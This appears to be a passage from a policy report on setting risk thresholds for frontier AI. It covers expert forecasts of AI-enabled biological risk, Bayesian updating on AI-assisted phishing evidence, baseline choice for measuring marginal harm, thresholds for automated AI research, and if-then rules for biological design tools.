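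Some months after o3's result, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different group of 77 experts and forecasters. Their median estimate of the risk in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, well below the 1.5 per cent a year that the first group had estimated for a model that could match virologists on a test. Because the groups differed, this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Another possible explanation is that the first group expected such a model to be far more useful in practice than o3 turned out to be. If so, their estimate was for a more dangerous kind of model, and a company that used the test result as a threshold would have reacted too early.

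The second survey also asked people to predict how many beginners would complete the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial. The figures below are the median predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 generalist forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, the biosecurity experts' were better, and the generalist forecasters' were better still, though the groups were too small for these differences to be statistically significant. The virologists' prediction for beginners without AI was more than four times too high, even though the question was about their own field, perhaps because people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it is to learn.

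Experts thus expected AI to take longer to do well on a written test than it did, and then overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. No simple correction, such as making every estimate more pessimistic, would have fixed both errors. It would be better to divide the question between machine learning engineers and virologists. Engineers can measure when a model reaches a certain result, so virologists don't need to forecast the date. Virologists can explain what that result would allow an attacker to do, but their answer should be checked against trials of real beginners.

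The survey also shows one way to identify better judges. The Forecasting Research Institute scored everyone on 12 questions whose answers later became known. The top 15 people were ten generalist forecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Their median estimate of the epidemic risk was 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole group. That difference is small compared with the spread within the whole group, where the middle half of estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. Being good at predicting a laboratory trial may also be weak evidence that someone can judge the risk of a rare catastrophe.

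### Revising an estimate as evidence arrives

After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who took a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. They had no agreed method for deciding how much the new evidence should count. Jackson and colleagues propose such a method for cyber attacks. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of the factors that lead to harm, with probabilities for how each factor affects the next. Given new evidence about one factor, a computer updates the estimates for the others.

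Suppose analysts believe there is a 20 per cent chance that a model makes phishing much more successful. They run a test that gives a positive result 90 per cent of the time if the model has this effect and 30 per cent if it doesn't. After a positive result, the chance rises to 43 per cent, because (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43. Banks then report more successful phishing, which is three times as likely if the model has this effect as if it doesn't. This raises the chance to 69 per cent. A company could commit in advance to act at 50 per cent, and it would be clear which evidence had triggered the decision.

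Such a network can also include factors that depend on each other. In the $68 billion estimate, Anterola and colleagues treated the ten kinds of attack as separate, although passwords stolen by phishing often lead to ransomware, so they may have counted some harm twice. A network could include that link. But experts still have to supply the probabilities, and those who disagree will get different answers from the same network. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method with AI-assisted phishing and deliberately do not propose a definitive threshold.

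### What to compare a model with

All these methods measure the harm that a model adds, so the result depends on what the analyst compares the model with. The Frontier Model Forum warned that in biology, comparing each model only with the latest tools can make a growing risk look normal. Suppose each new model raises forgers' chance of success by 20 per cent, and a company will act only if a model doubles that chance. If the company compared each model with its predecessor, no model would cross the threshold, even though the chance of success would be about six times as high after ten models. If the company instead compared each model with a fixed starting point, the fourth would cross the threshold.

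The moving comparison is the right one for decisions about a single release, because if criminals can already use an older model, withholding a slightly better one prevents only the extra harm that the better one would do. But it is the wrong basis for deciding how strong the whole industry's protections should be. A company could report both comparisons with little extra effort.

A fixed baseline can be hard to find. SaferAI's method requires an estimate of the risk with little or no AI, taken from historical records. The $500 billion figure for cybercrime is meant to be that baseline, but it dates from early 2026, when criminals were already using AI, so it probably includes some of the harm it should exclude.

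Thresholds for automated AI research raise the same problem because they refer to a normal pace of progress. Anterola and colleagues propose a shared threshold of progress at five times the normal pace for at least three months. They recommend fixing the normal pace at that of a past period, such as 2024. If analysts kept recalculating the normal pace, steadily accelerating progress would keep raising it and might never cross the threshold.

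They based the multiple of five on OpenAI's wording, which they showed is closer to Anthropic's than it looks. Three months at five times the normal pace produces 15 months' worth of progress, a gain of 12 months, which is the same gain as from a year at twice the normal pace.

Anterola and colleagues measured progress with an index that combines scores from many tests. On Anthropic's version of the index, its models gained 16 points in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and another 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, about 2.7 times as fast. From these figures, Anterola and colleagues concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed their threshold, although the pace was more than double the baseline for over four months. With the shared threshold, no one would need to settle whether Anthropic was right to credit its human researchers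 with the gain, but a company could cross it just by buying more computers. Anterola and colleagues accept this because faster progress brings other dangers forward whatever causes it.

### If-then thresholds for biological design tools

Policymakers who can't get a credible probability can still agree in advance what to do if a particular ability appears. RAND researchers propose this for biological design tools, specialised AI models that help scientists design or analyse molecules such as proteins. University laboratories develop many of these tools and publish them openly, so the large companies' safety frameworks don't apply to them.

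In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), Lee and five colleagues link specific hazardous abilities to thresholds and policy responses, including steps governments can take before a tool reaches a threshold. They argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to particular advances in these tools, and that current rules are too slow to address new dangers. Some specialists already supported the idea. Participants in a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly favoured concrete triggers with predefined responses, and wanted measurable indicators instead of broad hypothetical scenarios.

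The companies' frameworks work the same way, and Murray and colleagues criticise them for it. Without an estimate of the risk, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether that is enough. An if-then rule might require a university to restrict access to any design tool that passes a certain test. An inspector could tell whether the university had complied, but not whether the restriction had prevented one attack in ten or nine in ten.

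For biological tools, though, the alternative isn't yet available, since Anterola and colleagues couldn't produce a biological estimate even for general-purpose models, which are much better studied. An if-then rule can start with the judgement of biologists who know which abilities would be most dangerous, and governments can replace its thresholds when better estimates exist. Its main practical weakness is enforcement, because a university can't recall a tool that thousands of people have already downloaded, whereas a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. Someone would therefore have to test the tool before publication, and the response would have to be ready by then.
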